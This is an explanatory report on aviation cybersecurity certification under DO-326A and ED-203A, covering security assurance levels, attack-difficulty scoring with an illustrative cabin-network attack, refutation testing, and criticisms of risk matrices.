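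A SAL applies to an individual measure, so one threat condition can involve several measures with different SALs. Torens's *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, links SALs to the severity classes as follows.

| Severity class of the threat condition | SAL according to Torens |
|---|---|
| No safety effect | 0 |
| Minor | 1 |
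| Major | 2 |
| Hazardous | At least 3 |
| Catastrophic | Two independent, diverse and isolated measures, one at SAL 3 and one at SAL 2 |

Torens states in the text that hazardous and catastrophic conditions both require at least SAL 3, and that catastrophic conditions require the second measure. The other pairings of severity and SAL appear only in a table of the certification plans that DO-326A recommends for each severity class. Torens notes that DO-326A defines no security levels, so the SAL column seems to be his own combination of the two standards.

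Wind River writes that applicants will generally need more than one measure but that the standard does not specify the number, whereas Torens reports that a catastrophic condition requires two. Both could be right if two is the minimum for the worst class and there is otherwise no set number, but neither account confirms this. Torens is the better guide because his description is more specific, while Wind River's is a marketing document that covers DO-356A briefly. His account is still second-hand, so an applicant would need to check the standard.

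Torens requires the two measures to be independent, diverse and isolated, but doesn't define these terms. In ordinary engineering usage, independent measures don't rely on the same component, diverse measures work in different ways so that one technique won't defeat both, and isolated measures are separated so that breaking one doesn't give access to the other. These conditions address the weakness that duplicate computers have against an attacker. The Italian directive has the same aim but doesn't specify the number of measures. It requires that no single vulnerability, if attacked, can lead to a catastrophic event.

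Unlike development assurance levels (DALs), SALs are no higher for catastrophic conditions than for hazardous ones. The extra protection comes from the second measure. This makes sense if the main worry is an unknown flaw, because more rigorous development makes a flaw less likely, but a second measure can still stop the attacker if a flaw remains.

SAL 1 has caused some difficulty because the matrix accepts every minor threat condition without requiring any measure. At the 2017 meeting, a Boeing member complained that SAL 1 counted for nothing under the draft. The member wanted credit for it where a system with little or no effect of its own is the interface to something more important, and worried that suppliers would otherwise not care about security requirements for such systems. The definition Wind River reproduces gives SAL 1 a modest role as extra protection.

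### How assurance affects the score

The score and the SAL are linked, because a manufacturer can hardly claim many points for a measure that nobody has checked. The Honeywell method presented in 2017 based the trust in a security control on the DAL of the system that contains it. The committees also discussed an alternative that allowed a higher number if the applicant could meet the SAL objectives for the control. Both were proposals for a draft, and how far the published standard ties the points to the SAL is unconfirmed.

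The Italian directive uses a simpler method. Its assurance levels run from E to A, like DALs. If the risk is acceptable, the level is E, which requires nothing extra. If the risk is unacceptable, the severity class determines the level, from D for minor to A for catastrophic. Likelihood therefore affects only whether any assurance is needed.

In the directive's example, a communication computer has DAL C and is more exposed than the flight control computer, which is well separated from outside connections. The analysts rate the risk to the communication computer as hazardous and occasional, which is unacceptable, so it needs assurance level B. The directive doesn't allow a DAL lower than the assurance level, so the computer's DAL also rises from C to B. The possibility of an attack can therefore require a component's ordinary development to be more rigorous.

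Some equipment receives a SAL before anyone knows which aircraft it will go into. EASA lets equipment makers include measures with SALs in items it approves separately from any aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer can then take credit for those measures, depending on its own risk assessment. Under Torens's rule, a SAL 2 measure could be enough against a major threat condition on one aircraft but could not be the only protection on another where the same attack would be hazardous.

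### What the class fixes and what it leaves open

For an airliner, the severity class sets the highest acceptable level of threat and the minimum SAL of the measures the applicant relies on. According to Torens, a catastrophic condition also requires a second measure. The severity class does not affect the protection score, because worse consequences do not make an attack harder to carry out.

The applicant still has to decide which routes to analyse, how many points each one earns and which measures to use. Engineers also have to judge whether two measures are independent. The matrix covers one threat condition at a time, so the result depends on engineers having rated the right combinations. A Boeing member asked in 2017 what the overall effect would be if an attacker could do two things at once that each had a minor effect. Rated separately, both would be acceptable at any level of threat,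 but together they could amount to a major condition.

The limits can also differ between types of aircraft. According to EASA, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the context and the product's certification criteria, so the same major-severity risk can be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

This difference can only concern the major column of the matrix. The matrix treats a major threat condition with a high level of threat as unacceptable, but EASA's example suggests that a helicopter manufacturer could have that combination accepted. EASA doesn't explain the example or provide a separate matrix for helicopters. The ASTM practice for small aeroplanes goes further in the same direction, with a higher threshold.

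The severity class therefore describes the effect in the same terms on every aircraft, while the regulator decides how much risk of that effect to accept. The accepted risk may change for some aircraft. RTCA's *March 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Final* (2025) mentions coming updates to AMC 20-42 and to the rules for helicopters, and an update to EASA's small-aeroplane code that recognises the ASTM guidelines. The minutes don't describe how the updates would treat major threat conditions.

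### A worked example: an attack from the cabin

Suppose the airliner with the wireless unit also has a cabin network for passenger Wi-Fi, and a gateway connects that network to the unit, which loads navigation databases on the ground. The committees discussed a similar case in 2017, an interface between the cabin and maintenance networks. In their scenarios, a passenger floods the connection with traffic or uses a password to change the gateway's configuration.

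All the points and cut-offs in this example are invented. Each factor gets 0 to 10 points, and the points add up to a protection score between 0 and 30. A score of 0 to 5 means a very high level of threat, 6 to 11 high, 12 to 17 moderate, 18 to 23 low, and 24 to 30 extremely low.

Flooding the connection would be easy and might score only 3 for difficulty, which means a very high level of threat. But the airline could load the database by cable instead, so the effect would be minor and the risk would be acceptable under the matrix without further protection.

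The more serious threat condition is the false approach path that leads the aeroplane towards a hillside, which engineers have rated as catastrophic. In this scenario, a passenger logs in to the gateway during boarding with the factory-set password, opens a connection to the wireless unit and sends it a database with lowered heights. The assessor scores the attack as follows:

- Preparation earns 4 points. The password is in a manual on the internet, but the attacker also needs to know the database format and prepare a plausible file.
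- The window of opportunity earns 3. The unit only accepts databases on the ground, but passengers are on board with the cabin network running several times a day.
- Execution earns 4, because the attacker needs some skill but only standard tools.

The attack's difficulty score totals 11, which means a high level of threat. The matrix rates a high threat with a catastrophic effect as unacceptable. The score would have to reach 24 for the risk to be acceptable.

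The manufacturer adds a digital signature check to the navigation computers, so that they reject any database the supplier has not signed. The attacker now needs either the supplier's secret key or an unpublished flaw in the check. The preparation score rises to 9 and the execution score to 8, while the window score stays at 3. The total is 20, which makes the level of threat low. This is a large improvement, but a low level of threat is still unacceptable when the failure would be catastrophic.

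The second measure is a guarded switch that physically disconnects the wireless unit from the gateway unless a mechanic is loading data. Mechanics usually load data with no passengers on board, so an attacker would have to hide a device in the cabin and wait. The window score rises to 8, for a total of 25.

| Protection | Preparation | Window | Execution | Total | Level of threat | Result if catastrophic |
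|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-set password only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | High | Unacceptable |
| Signature check added | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 | Low | Unacceptable |
| Signature check and switch added | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 | Extremely low | Acceptable |

Under Torens's rule, the signature check could be the SAL 3 measure and the switch the SAL 2 measure. They work in different ways, and an attacker who defeats the signature check still cannot close the switch. If the manufacturer replaced the switch with a software setting in the navigation computers, one flaw might let an attacker bypass both. The score of 25 would then be too high, because it would count two obstacles when the attacker faces only one.

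The result also applies only to the route from the cabin. Malware on a mechanic's laptop could reach the navigation computers during loading without going through the gateway, so the switch would not stop it. If that route scored 21, the catastrophic threat condition would still be unacceptable. The manufacturer might do better to put the second measure in the navigation computers, where every route ends, for example by having them compare the heights in the database with a separately loaded terrain map.

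### The same attack one class lower

Now suppose that a separate terrain warning, which the attacker cannot reach, would reliably give the pilots enough time to climb away. The safety team agrees to rate the threat condition as hazardous. The attack is the same, so its scores do not change.

The score of 11 with only the factory-set password is still unacceptable. Adding the signature check gives a score of 20, which is now acceptable because a hazardous condition allows a low level of threat. After the move down one class, the manufacturer no longer needs the switch for certification, but the signature check still needs SAL 3.

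The next class down, major, requires a score of 12, and the original design falls one point short. Giving each aircraft its own gateway password might add two points to the preparation score and make the risk acceptable.

| Severity class | Highest acceptable level of threat | Score needed (illustrative) | Protection that reaches it (illustrative score) | SAL under Torens's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
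| Catastrophic | Extremely low | 24 | Signature check and switch (25) | 3 and 2 |
| Hazardous | Low | 18 | Signature check (20) | 3 |
| Major | Moderate | 12 | Separate password for each aircraft (13) | 2 |
| Minor | Very high | 0 | No addition (11) | None needed |

Lowering the severity class from catastrophic to hazardous reduces the score and the number of measures needed, and lowering it again to major reduces the score needed and the SAL. A disagreement about the severity class can therefore greatly affect the cost of the design.

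### The judgement behind the points

Small changes in the points can matter as much as a change of class. If another assessor gave the original attack 5 points for preparation, the total would be 12, and a major threat condition would need no new measure. If the assessor took 3 points off the signature check because similar software often has unpublished flaws, its score would fall to 17, and the hazardous condition would become unacceptable again.

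Members of the drafting committees had trouble agreeing on such points. The American members called the scoring approach in the European draft the Airbus method and the one in the original DO-356 the Honeywell method, and Boeing proposed its own. At the 2017 meeting, they recalled an example that the avionics company Teledyne had resolved in ten minutes. At an earlier meeting in Hamburg, the committees had spent eight hours on it with the European method without finishing. The only person there who knew the method well, a security architect from Airbus, could not explain how he had assigned the points.

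The Boeing proposal included how easy an attack would be to carry out, which its proposers considered the more cautious approach. One member feared that including it could make the risk look lower. An FAA member saw the whole exercise differently, arguing that controls either work or they don't.

These disputes were about a draft. The committees published the standard the following year, so the disputes don't show that assessors disagree as much when using the final text. But assessors applying the published factors still have to judge, for example, how expert an attacker must be.

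A Boeing member also asked what would happen if a design had "enough points but there are still holes". The member wanted the scoring tied to robustness and penetration testing, so that someone other than the analyst could look for weaknesses before the aeroplane entered service. In the discussion of the Airbus example, the committees treated the early scores as a way to compare design options. The manufacturer must later confirm the scores through verification and through refutation, meaning analysis and testing from the attacker's side to try to show that a protection fails.

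## What does a security assurance level oblige a developer to do?

A security assurance level (SAL) obliges a developer to produce evidence that a security measure works, but it doesn't make the measure stronger. A four-digit code on a maintenance port is a weak measure even if the developer has reviewed every line of software behind it, because an attacker needs at most 10,000 guesses. The protection score rates how hard the measure should make an attack, and the SAL sets how thoroughly the developer has to show that it does.

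Butcher's (2021) guide for a British aerospace research programme, *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, quotes two aims of assurance from DO-326A: measures should perform as intended, and the finished product should be "acceptably free of known and exploitable vulnerabilities". Ordinary software development already meets the first aim fairly well, and most of what ED-203A adds is meant to meet the second.

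### The 39 objectives

Blecken and colleagues count 39 assurance objectives in ED-203A. Each objective is a result that the developer has to show, for example that the source code follows a security coding standard. The developer mostly decides how to achieve it. According to EUROCAE (2026), the committee's general approach is to define security objectives rather than particular technical solutions.

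Objectives can apply to the whole aircraft, to a system, or to an item, which is a single piece of software or hardware. Of the 39 objectives, 32 apply to items. The supplier who writes the signature check for the navigation computers therefore has to deal with much of the list, even though the aircraft manufacturer did the risk assessment.

Some objectives are security-specific, with no equivalent in ordinary development. At item level these cover finding vulnerabilities, refutation, deployment, and monitoring and managing security afterwards. The rest are security development objectives, which follow the usual steps of requirements, design and verification but also take an attacker into account. For the signature check, the developer would have to write down what the check assumes about its surroundings and consider whether somebody could bypass it or tamper with it. The design needs a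 security architecture that shows which parts of the software provide protection. The tests need to include the kinds of abnormal input an attacker would send.

Although a SAL is assigned to a security measure, the search for vulnerabilities also covers the assets that the measure protects, including components bought off the shelf. A commercial library that unpacks database files has no security function, but a flaw in it could let an attacker take over the navigation computer before the signature check runs. Lomas recommends a full list of hardware and software components so the team can trace any vulnerable library in use.

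### What each level adds

All 39 objectives apply at SAL 3. SAL 2 relaxes mainly the development objectives, so a SAL 2 developer still has to look for weaknesses as an attacker would but needs less evidence of how the security measure was built. SAL 0 applies to every item that has no higher level.

The number of objectives at SAL 1 and SAL 2 is unconfirmed. At a 2017 meeting of the drafting committees, one member mentioned source code review as a SAL 3 objective, according to the minutes RTCA published. The committees also added an objective, for SAL 3 only, that someone must be able to monitor whether a measure is still effective. Both objectives come from the draft and may have changed before publication.

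Torens gives a coarser picture from DO-326A, which sets out the certification plans it recommends for each severity class.

| SAL, as Torens matches it to severity | Recommended plans | Of these, plans that need independence | Plans left to negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (catastrophic or hazardous) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 (major) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 (minor) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 (no safety effect) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

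Independence means someone other than the developer does the checking. Moving from SAL 2 to SAL 3 in this table changes who does some of the work but not the number of plans. At SAL 1, the applicant and the regulator settle everything case by case, so a supplier can't tell in advance what the level will cost.

### Refutation

Refutation is the largest addition to normal aviation practice. Butcher quotes ED-203A's explanation that the term is new and that the older standards for aircraft, software and hardware don't use it, though they discuss some of the same activities.

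Verification checks a system against its requirements, such as "the navigation computer shall reject any database without a valid signature". The tester loads a genuine file, an altered file and an unsigned file, and checks whether the computer meets the requirement. Refutation starts from an attacker's goal, which here is to get the computer to accept a false database. The tester might send a file whose header gives the wrong length, cut the power halfway through the signature check, or look for a maintenance command that skips it. The requirements may not mention any of these attacks. ED-203A recommends that developers keep the two activities separate because they have different starting points.

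The sources differ on what the tester is trying to refute. Lomas assumes the system is insecure unless proven otherwise, so the tester tries to refute the claim that an exploitable weakness exists. Butcher mostly agrees, but also describes testers as trying to disprove that the system meets its security requirement. In either case, testers make serious attempts to break in, and the evidence is a record of failed attempts.

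ED-203A sets three objectives for this work. Developers must analyse the design to find new vulnerabilities. They must run tests to show how exposed the vulnerabilities are and to challenge the earlier evaluation of them. They must also have a test plan, complete it, and explain any discrepancies in the results. Butcher puts the test plan in the plan for security aspects of certification, which the regulator normally has to approve.

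#### Analysis, fuzzing and penetration testing

The standard lists five techniques, and each misses things that another can catch.

Static analysis examines source code without running it and flags risky constructions. It can check code that tests rarely run, but it raises false alarms and finds some errors that no outsider could trigger. Formal proof shows mathematically that, for every possible input, code has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory. It covers only the stated properties, and it gives little assurance about a purchased library supplied without source code.

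Dynamic analysis checks a running program for events such as a write to the wrong part of memory. It is often combined with fuzzing, in which a tool automatically alters valid inputs and feeds the results to the system. Testing every input is impractical because a single eight-byte field has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, which would take about 58 million years to test at 10,000 a second. Many fuzzers therefore keep the altered inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further.

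Automatic alteration helps because engineers who know what a file should look like tend to test variations on that form. But a fuzzer mainly detects crashes and hangs. If the navigation computer accepted a false database without an error, the fuzzer would probably record a normal run, unless the developer had built in checks that define a wrong result. Fuzzing alone is therefore better at finding attacks that disable a system than attacks that make it give false information, and the second kind can be more dangerous during an approach.

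Penetration testers try to exploit weaknesses to read or change something that matters. They can combine steps, such as using a forgotten debugging port to reach a key. Because they usually come in through interfaces that an attacker could also reach, the weaknesses they find are likely to be exploitable. Lomas wants testers to have access to the design team, the documentation, the source code and equipment that fully represents the avionics in use, which is more than an outside attacker would have. Butcher accepts that testers with inside knowledge find more, but also recommends some tests without it, since those copy the methods an attacker is likely to use.

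#### How much refutation is enough?

Butcher's guide exists because a British working group found that ED-203A gave no guidance on the quantity or quality of refutation. For fuzzing, Butcher proposes that the test plan define when a campaign may start and stop. It may start once the initial inputs exercise enough of the code. The stopping rule should depend on how complicated the system and its inputs are, how many tests the hardware can run per second, and the SAL of the measure under test. A higher SAL would mean a longer campaign.

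That is one expert's recommendation, and the standard doesn't require it. Two measures can both be rated SAL 3 after very different amounts of attack testing, and the value of a list of failed attacks depends on the skill of the people who tried them. The regulator's approval of the plan is the main safeguard against a token effort. Results are also hard to reproduce, because fuzzers choose their alterations at random. Butcher advises against reusing the same random sequence, since variety finds more flaws, and suggests that developers save every input that caused a failure and replay it after the repair.

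When testers find a flaw, the best course is to fix it and test again. If the developer can't, Butcher gives three alternatives: protect it with a suitable measure, deal with it elsewhere in the aircraft, or argue that the risk of exploitation is low enough to accept. The flaw then goes into a record called the vulnerability dossier. ED-203A warns that some vulnerabilities were known for years as ordinary bugs before anyone saw how to attack them. Butcher concludes that calling a bug harmless should take as strong an argument as calling it exploitable.

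### SAL compared with DAL

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has its own objectives for each development assurance level (DAL). Torens counts 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Severity determines the level on both the development and security assurance scales, but it affects different requirements in each.

| | DAL under DO-178C | SAL under ED-203A |
|---|---|---|
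| What has the level | Software that could contribute to a failure condition | A measure that guards against a threat condition |
| Grades | E to A | 0 to 3 |
| Objectives at the top grade | 71, of which 30 need independence | 39 |
| Starting point for tests | Requirements | Requirements and the attacker's goals |

The number of objectives in ED-203A and DO-178C is a poor guide to the relative effort they require, because some of ED-203A's objectives apply to the whole aircraft and DO-178C covers only software.

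An item can have a high DAL and a low SAL, or the reverse. Suppose navigation software has DAL A because a wrong path could be catastrophic. If nobody wrote a requirement to reject forged databases, the software can meet all 71 objectives and still load a forged one. It contains no security measure, so its SAL is 0. The failure of the cabin gateway might only inconvenience the crew, which would suggest DAL D. But if the manufacturer relies on a filter in that gateway to keep passengers from reaching the navigation computers, the filter could need SAL 3.

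Even the most demanding tests in DO-178C can miss a flaw that an attacker would find. At level A, developers must measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the program's logic, using modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. In Butcher's illustration, a set of tests reaches 100% coverage and finds no errors. When the testers repeat the set and let the program keep its memory from one test to the next, coverage is still 100%, but a buffer overflow appears, in which the program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. Attackers often exploit such errors, and they do not have to restart the computer between attempts.

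#### Which evidence carries over

A developer can reuse work done for a DAL to meet security development objectives, as long as that work considered deliberate attacks. Reviews of requirements, design documents and robustness tests are the likely candidates for reuse. According to Torens, ED-203A explains how to extend an existing development process to cover security, and an appendix marks which objectives are security-specific. Blecken and colleagues caution that some development objectives still need extra security evidence.

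Developers get no credit from DO-178C work for identifying vulnerabilities or for refutation, because DO-178C has no corresponding activities. They can still reuse old test cases as a fuzzer's initial inputs, which saves some labour, but they still have to run the fuzzing campaign.

Evidence from outside aviation is harder to convert. Many commercial products have a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of information technology. The scheme has its own evaluation assurance levels (EALs), and in 2017 Dassault asked for a table matching SALs to EALs. The committees found no simple match. For example, one member pointed out that source code review appeared at SAL 3 in the draft but only from EAL4 in the Common Criteria. EASA held that an applicant could propose an equivalence and negotiate it with the authority.

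A certificate can also go out of date. ED-203A lets applicants claim credit for an earlier evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one type of product. Wind River notes that in 2011 the American scheme withdrew the profile for separation kernels, the software that keeps programs on a shared computer apart. It concludes that modern versions of its operating systems can't get credit this way. Wind River would benefit from the credit as a vendor, which makes its conclusion more believable.

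### The 2017 dispute over older software

At the 2017 meeting, the avionics maker Thales objected that the draft's SAL 2 objectives seemed to suit only functions whose purpose is security. It wanted them to cover stronger interfaces in older software already in use. For example, a supplier that changes an old program to discard malformed messages adds no new function but makes the program harder to attack.

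A Boeing member responded that the committees should re-examine what each SAL required, starting from the hazard. When the hazard had a minor effect or none, the member wanted SAL 1 to require a definite amount of work to show that a measure was robust enough. A Honeywell member answered that the risk assessment already showed whether a case needed SAL 2 or SAL 3, and that hardening was part of assurance. In the Honeywell member's view, the operating system was the measure, and hardening was work the developer did on it. An FAA member thought the two were making the same point.

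If hardening is a measure, a manufacturer can give it points and a SAL, and use it to argue that a risk is acceptable. If it is only assurance, it supports a measure that must already exist, and an old program without one gets no credit however robust its interfaces are. While discussing a related Thales comment, the editor from Airbus had proposed resolving this by stating that a security measure need not add functionality. The Boeing member was to propose new wording for SAL 2, and the next day the European committee noted that the SAL definitions no longer fitted their purpose.

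The published definitions do include hardening, but at SAL 1, which according to Torens is too low for a major threat condition.

#### The same question in 2025

Older equipment was still a concern when the committees met at EASA in Cologne in spring 2025. According to the minutes (RTCA, 2025), an EASA presenter argued for defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, against any threat condition. Members discussed adding a SAL 1 measure to the SAL 3 measure for hazardous conditions and to the SAL 2 measure for major ones. A Dassault member warned that the pairing for hazardous conditions could be a problem for legacy systems. Torens mentions a second measure only for catastrophic conditions, and the minutes don't make clear whether the pairings were proposals or interpretations of the existing text.

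A GE Aerospace member objected to using the term "unsafe condition" to justify the pairing for major conditions. The FAA reserves the term for catastrophic and hazardous cases, while EASA also includes frequent major ones, so a rule that relied on it could make the American and European systems diverge. The member also pointed out that "legacy" has no legal definition. A Boeing member suggested that if old equipment couldn't meet new minimum standards, its makers could propose an alternative means of compliance.

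The committees also disagreed about whether a SAL can apply to anything other than technology. EASA's presenter was willing to recognise SAL 1 for non-technical measures and for ground equipment. A Panasonic member saw a contradiction in giving an assurance level to ground equipment, which nobody certifies, and the GE Aerospace member said that SALs cover only technical solutions. The guarded switch in the cabin-attack example falls between these positions because it is hardware but protects the aeroplane only if mechanics leave it off. Another participant proposed accepting physical and operational controls where there is evidence that they work.

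The Dassault member considered the table that allocates SALs too controversial for a quick amendment and better left to Revision B, a full revision that would take several years. Answers to frequently asked questions went into a separate report, ER-042, partly because companies had urgent questions and a report could come out sooner. ER-042 is identical to RTCA's RR-003, according to *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026). It doesn't affect compliance, so the 2018 objectives still apply.

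### Keeping up the assurance in service

A SAL is based on what people knew about attacks when they did the tests, and that knowledge goes out of date. RTCA's *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness* (DO-355, 2020) applies once the aircraft has its type certificate. According to Torens, it covers software, components, ground support equipment, and the roles and training of operators' staff, and divides the duties for each between the operator and the company that holds the design approval.

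Under ED-203A's objectives on deployment, monitoring and vulnerability management, developers should nevertheless prepare for this period. Lomas adds that testers should look at how the manufacturer handles cryptographic keys, because a leaked key would defeat a signature check even if its code were flawless. EASA says that once the aircraft is in service, the operator should report information security occurrences to the product's designer or the certificate holder.

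Committee members also argued in 2017 about how closely to monitor a security measure in flight. One said that if nobody can detect that something has stopped working, it is safest to assume that it eventually will. Others resisted a general duty to keep security logs. A Teledyne member described a 20-year-old operating system with room for about one day of records and perhaps no way to send them off the aircraft, and another member noted that pilots would have no training to interpret security warnings. The committees settled on the objective to establish a capability to monitor effectiveness, without making logs compulsory. In 2025 they postponed further changes on logging until Revision B.

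The 2025 meeting also worked on guidance for scoring vulnerabilities and on timelines for dealing with them, which the drafters meant as suggestions. The Dassault member worried that authorities would turn the timelines into obligations. The GE Aerospace member was more worried that courts would eventually set the criteria if the industry didn't.

Modifications can also undo assurance. In Europe, a change that introduces a potential for unauthorized electronic access should count as major, even on an aircraft certified before cybersecurity rules existed. "Major" here grades the change and is unrelated to the severity class. AIA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* criticised DO-326A for using the product's threat condition to decide what evidence to submit, when other engineering fields look at the change itself. Nobody may ever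 have rated the threat conditions on an older aircraft, so even a small modification could require a wide risk assessment. The criticism led to the new guidance on changes in DO-326B.

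## Is attack difficulty a sound substitute for probability?

Attack difficulty is a sensible design target, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will happen. A limit of one in a billion per flight hour gives engineers a target and also lets passengers know how often to expect a failure. A finding that an attack would be extremely hard describes only the design. EASA blurs this difference when it tells applicants to combine severity with "the potentiality to attack (or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking)", as if one were simply the inverse of the other.

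### Why rate difficulty at all?

Regulators could have asked for an estimated probability of attack anyway, like those some American analysts have made for terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that such estimates mislead in a way that estimates for earthquakes or broken parts do not. Attackers can research several plans before choosing one, and their choice depends on what they learn. The defender may not know what they learned, so even well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probability.

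Difficulty is easier to check than probability. A tester can find out whether an attack needs a secret key, whether a port is active in flight and whether the necessary tools are on sale, but nobody can test a claim that hostile groups will attack a given airliner once in ten million hours.

Leaving the severity scale unchanged also lets safety and security engineers share it. If a security engineer proposes a new check on the navigation database, a safety engineer can rate the effect of a false rejection without knowing anything about attackers.

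Aviation's development assurance levels (DALs) set a precedent by dealing with programming mistakes without estimating their rate. But developers control the quality of their own work, whereas an attack can become easier without any change to the aeroplane.

### A determined attacker accepts difficulty

Difficulty does not deter every attacker. An intelligence service with a large budget and years to spare might even prefer a hard attack because defenders would not expect it.

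Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a formula behind several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect first. In that formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Aviation's "level of threat" is confusingly named, because it measures something closer to vulnerability. The aviation matrix omits the probability of an attack.

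Because of this omission, engineers don't have to guess at motives, but the chance of success also depends on the attacker. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only on a day when the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker waits until success is nearly certain. An assessor can't tell how patient the attacker is by inspecting the target, so the points given for a narrow window of opportunity are among the least reliable in the score.

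Attackers may also react to the rating itself. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts use technical difficulty to rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack is ranked first, the experts' prediction comes true however they arrived at it.

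In their main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. If the defender does nothing, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. B has a 60% chance of working. Defending only against B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

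Aircraft certification requires every route to a catastrophic threat condition to reach an extremely low level of threat, so an applicant cannot protect only against the likeliest attack. This is closer to the hedging Brown and Cox recommend. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's own alternative, a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. That model suits an agency dividing a budget between cities better than a regulator setting a minimum for one aeroplane.

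Difficulty can also reduce the number of attempts. If the attacker in the example can research both plans and gives up when neither would work, the chance of an attempt falls to 72%. So difficulty has some effect on likelihood, but how much depends on what attackers know and want.

The objection still applies to hazardous conditions, where a low level of threat is acceptable. Few people could carry out such an attack, but one capable group that wants to is enough.

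Such a group might find it easier to use a bomb, but that would not be a sound defence of the matrix if the electronic attack could reach many aeroplanes, because a bomb would do less damage. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), this kind of argument works for cars only if the easier attack causes at least the same damage, demands no more of the attacker in any respect, and cannot be prevented by the designer.

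### Ordered categories can misrank risks

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox also criticised risk matrices in general. One of his cases, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), applies an American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C, to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week.

| Leak | Spills per week | Fuel lost per week | Frequency rating | Severity rating | Risk |
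|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ounce, five times an hour | 840 | 52.5 pounds | Highest | Negligible | Medium |
| 10 pounds, once a week | 1 | 10 pounds | Highest | Marginal or critical | High |

The matrix gives the higher rating to the leak that loses less than a fifth as much fuel as the other. Both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency category, so their ratings don't reflect the 840-fold difference in frequency. Severity is rated for each spill separately.

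The aviation matrix has a similar weakness for minor threat conditions, which are acceptable at every level of threat. An attack with minor effects is therefore acceptable whether it would happen once or any passenger could repeat it on every flight.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that using a risk matrix can be worse than ranking risks at random if severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common. Aviation deliberately creates this pattern by requiring the most protection against the most severe attacks.

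The usual answer is that in certification, engineers use the matrix to decide whether each threat condition is acceptable, not to choose between a hazardous attack and a catastrophic one. This answers much of Cox's criticism, which is about comparing risks and dividing money between them.

Even with a pass mark, the matrix can accept a larger risk than one it rejects. Suppose a major attack would succeed ten times a year and injure one person each time, while a catastrophic one would succeed once in 20 years and kill 300. The first would cause ten injuries a year and the second an average of 15 deaths. If the first attack were easy and the second extremely hard, the matrix would reject the first and accept the second. These figures are invented, and nobody has the real figures needed to tell whether such pairs of attacks exist.

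The matrix also sets no limit on the total risk from attacks, whereas the one-in-a-billion limit for failures is a share of a target for the whole aircraft. An aeroplane with five acceptable catastrophic threat conditions and one with fifty therefore both pass, and nobody can calculate how much riskier the second one is.

### How far do assessors agree?

Engineers who disagree about a valve's failure rate can test more valves, but assessors who disagree about a difficulty score have no comparable way to settle it. The committee members who spent eight hours on one example in Hamburg were using a draft, but agreement between assessors has been measured on a closely related scale.

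That scale is in ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation method that accompanies the Common Criteria. Assessors add up points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity and the equipment. *Formalization of Software Risk Assessment Results in Legal Metrology* (Esche, Salwiczek and Grasso Toro, 2019) describes a comparison between five bodies that check measuring instruments against EU law. Their assessors trained together, then rated two threats to each of two weighing systems, a complex cloud-based one and a simple truck weighbridge.

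Not every body rated every threat. For each threat it rated, a body chose its own attack path and converted the points into a risk score from 1 to 5. Germany's national metrology institute, which developed the procedure, normally asks manufacturers for more protection when the score is 4 or 5.

| System and threat | Risk scores | Scores that would call for more protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud system, false measurements | 4, 1, 4, 4, 3 | 3 of 5 |
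| Cloud system, altered software | 2, 1, 5, 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Weighbridge, false measurements | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Weighbridge, altered software | 1, 3, 3 | 0 of 3 |

The bodies scored the weighbridge differently but would all have made the same decision about it. For the cloud system, which has more in common with an airliner, whether a manufacturer needed more protection would have depended on which body it went to.

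Much of the disagreement arose because the bodies considered different attacks. One considered a small change to the existing software, and another considered writing new software, which takes far more time and skill. Bodies that chose similar attacks usually reached similar totals, even when they divided the points differently. For example, one might assume an expert working quickly and another a layperson working slowly.

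Assessors agree more when they don't have to choose the attack. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, had eight people score 25 threats after two practice examples. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance, and for each threat the questionnaire fixed the architecture with the highest band, so raters may have had few bands to disagree over. In certification, assessors also have to choose the threat scenarios, and the regulator cannot simply supply them.

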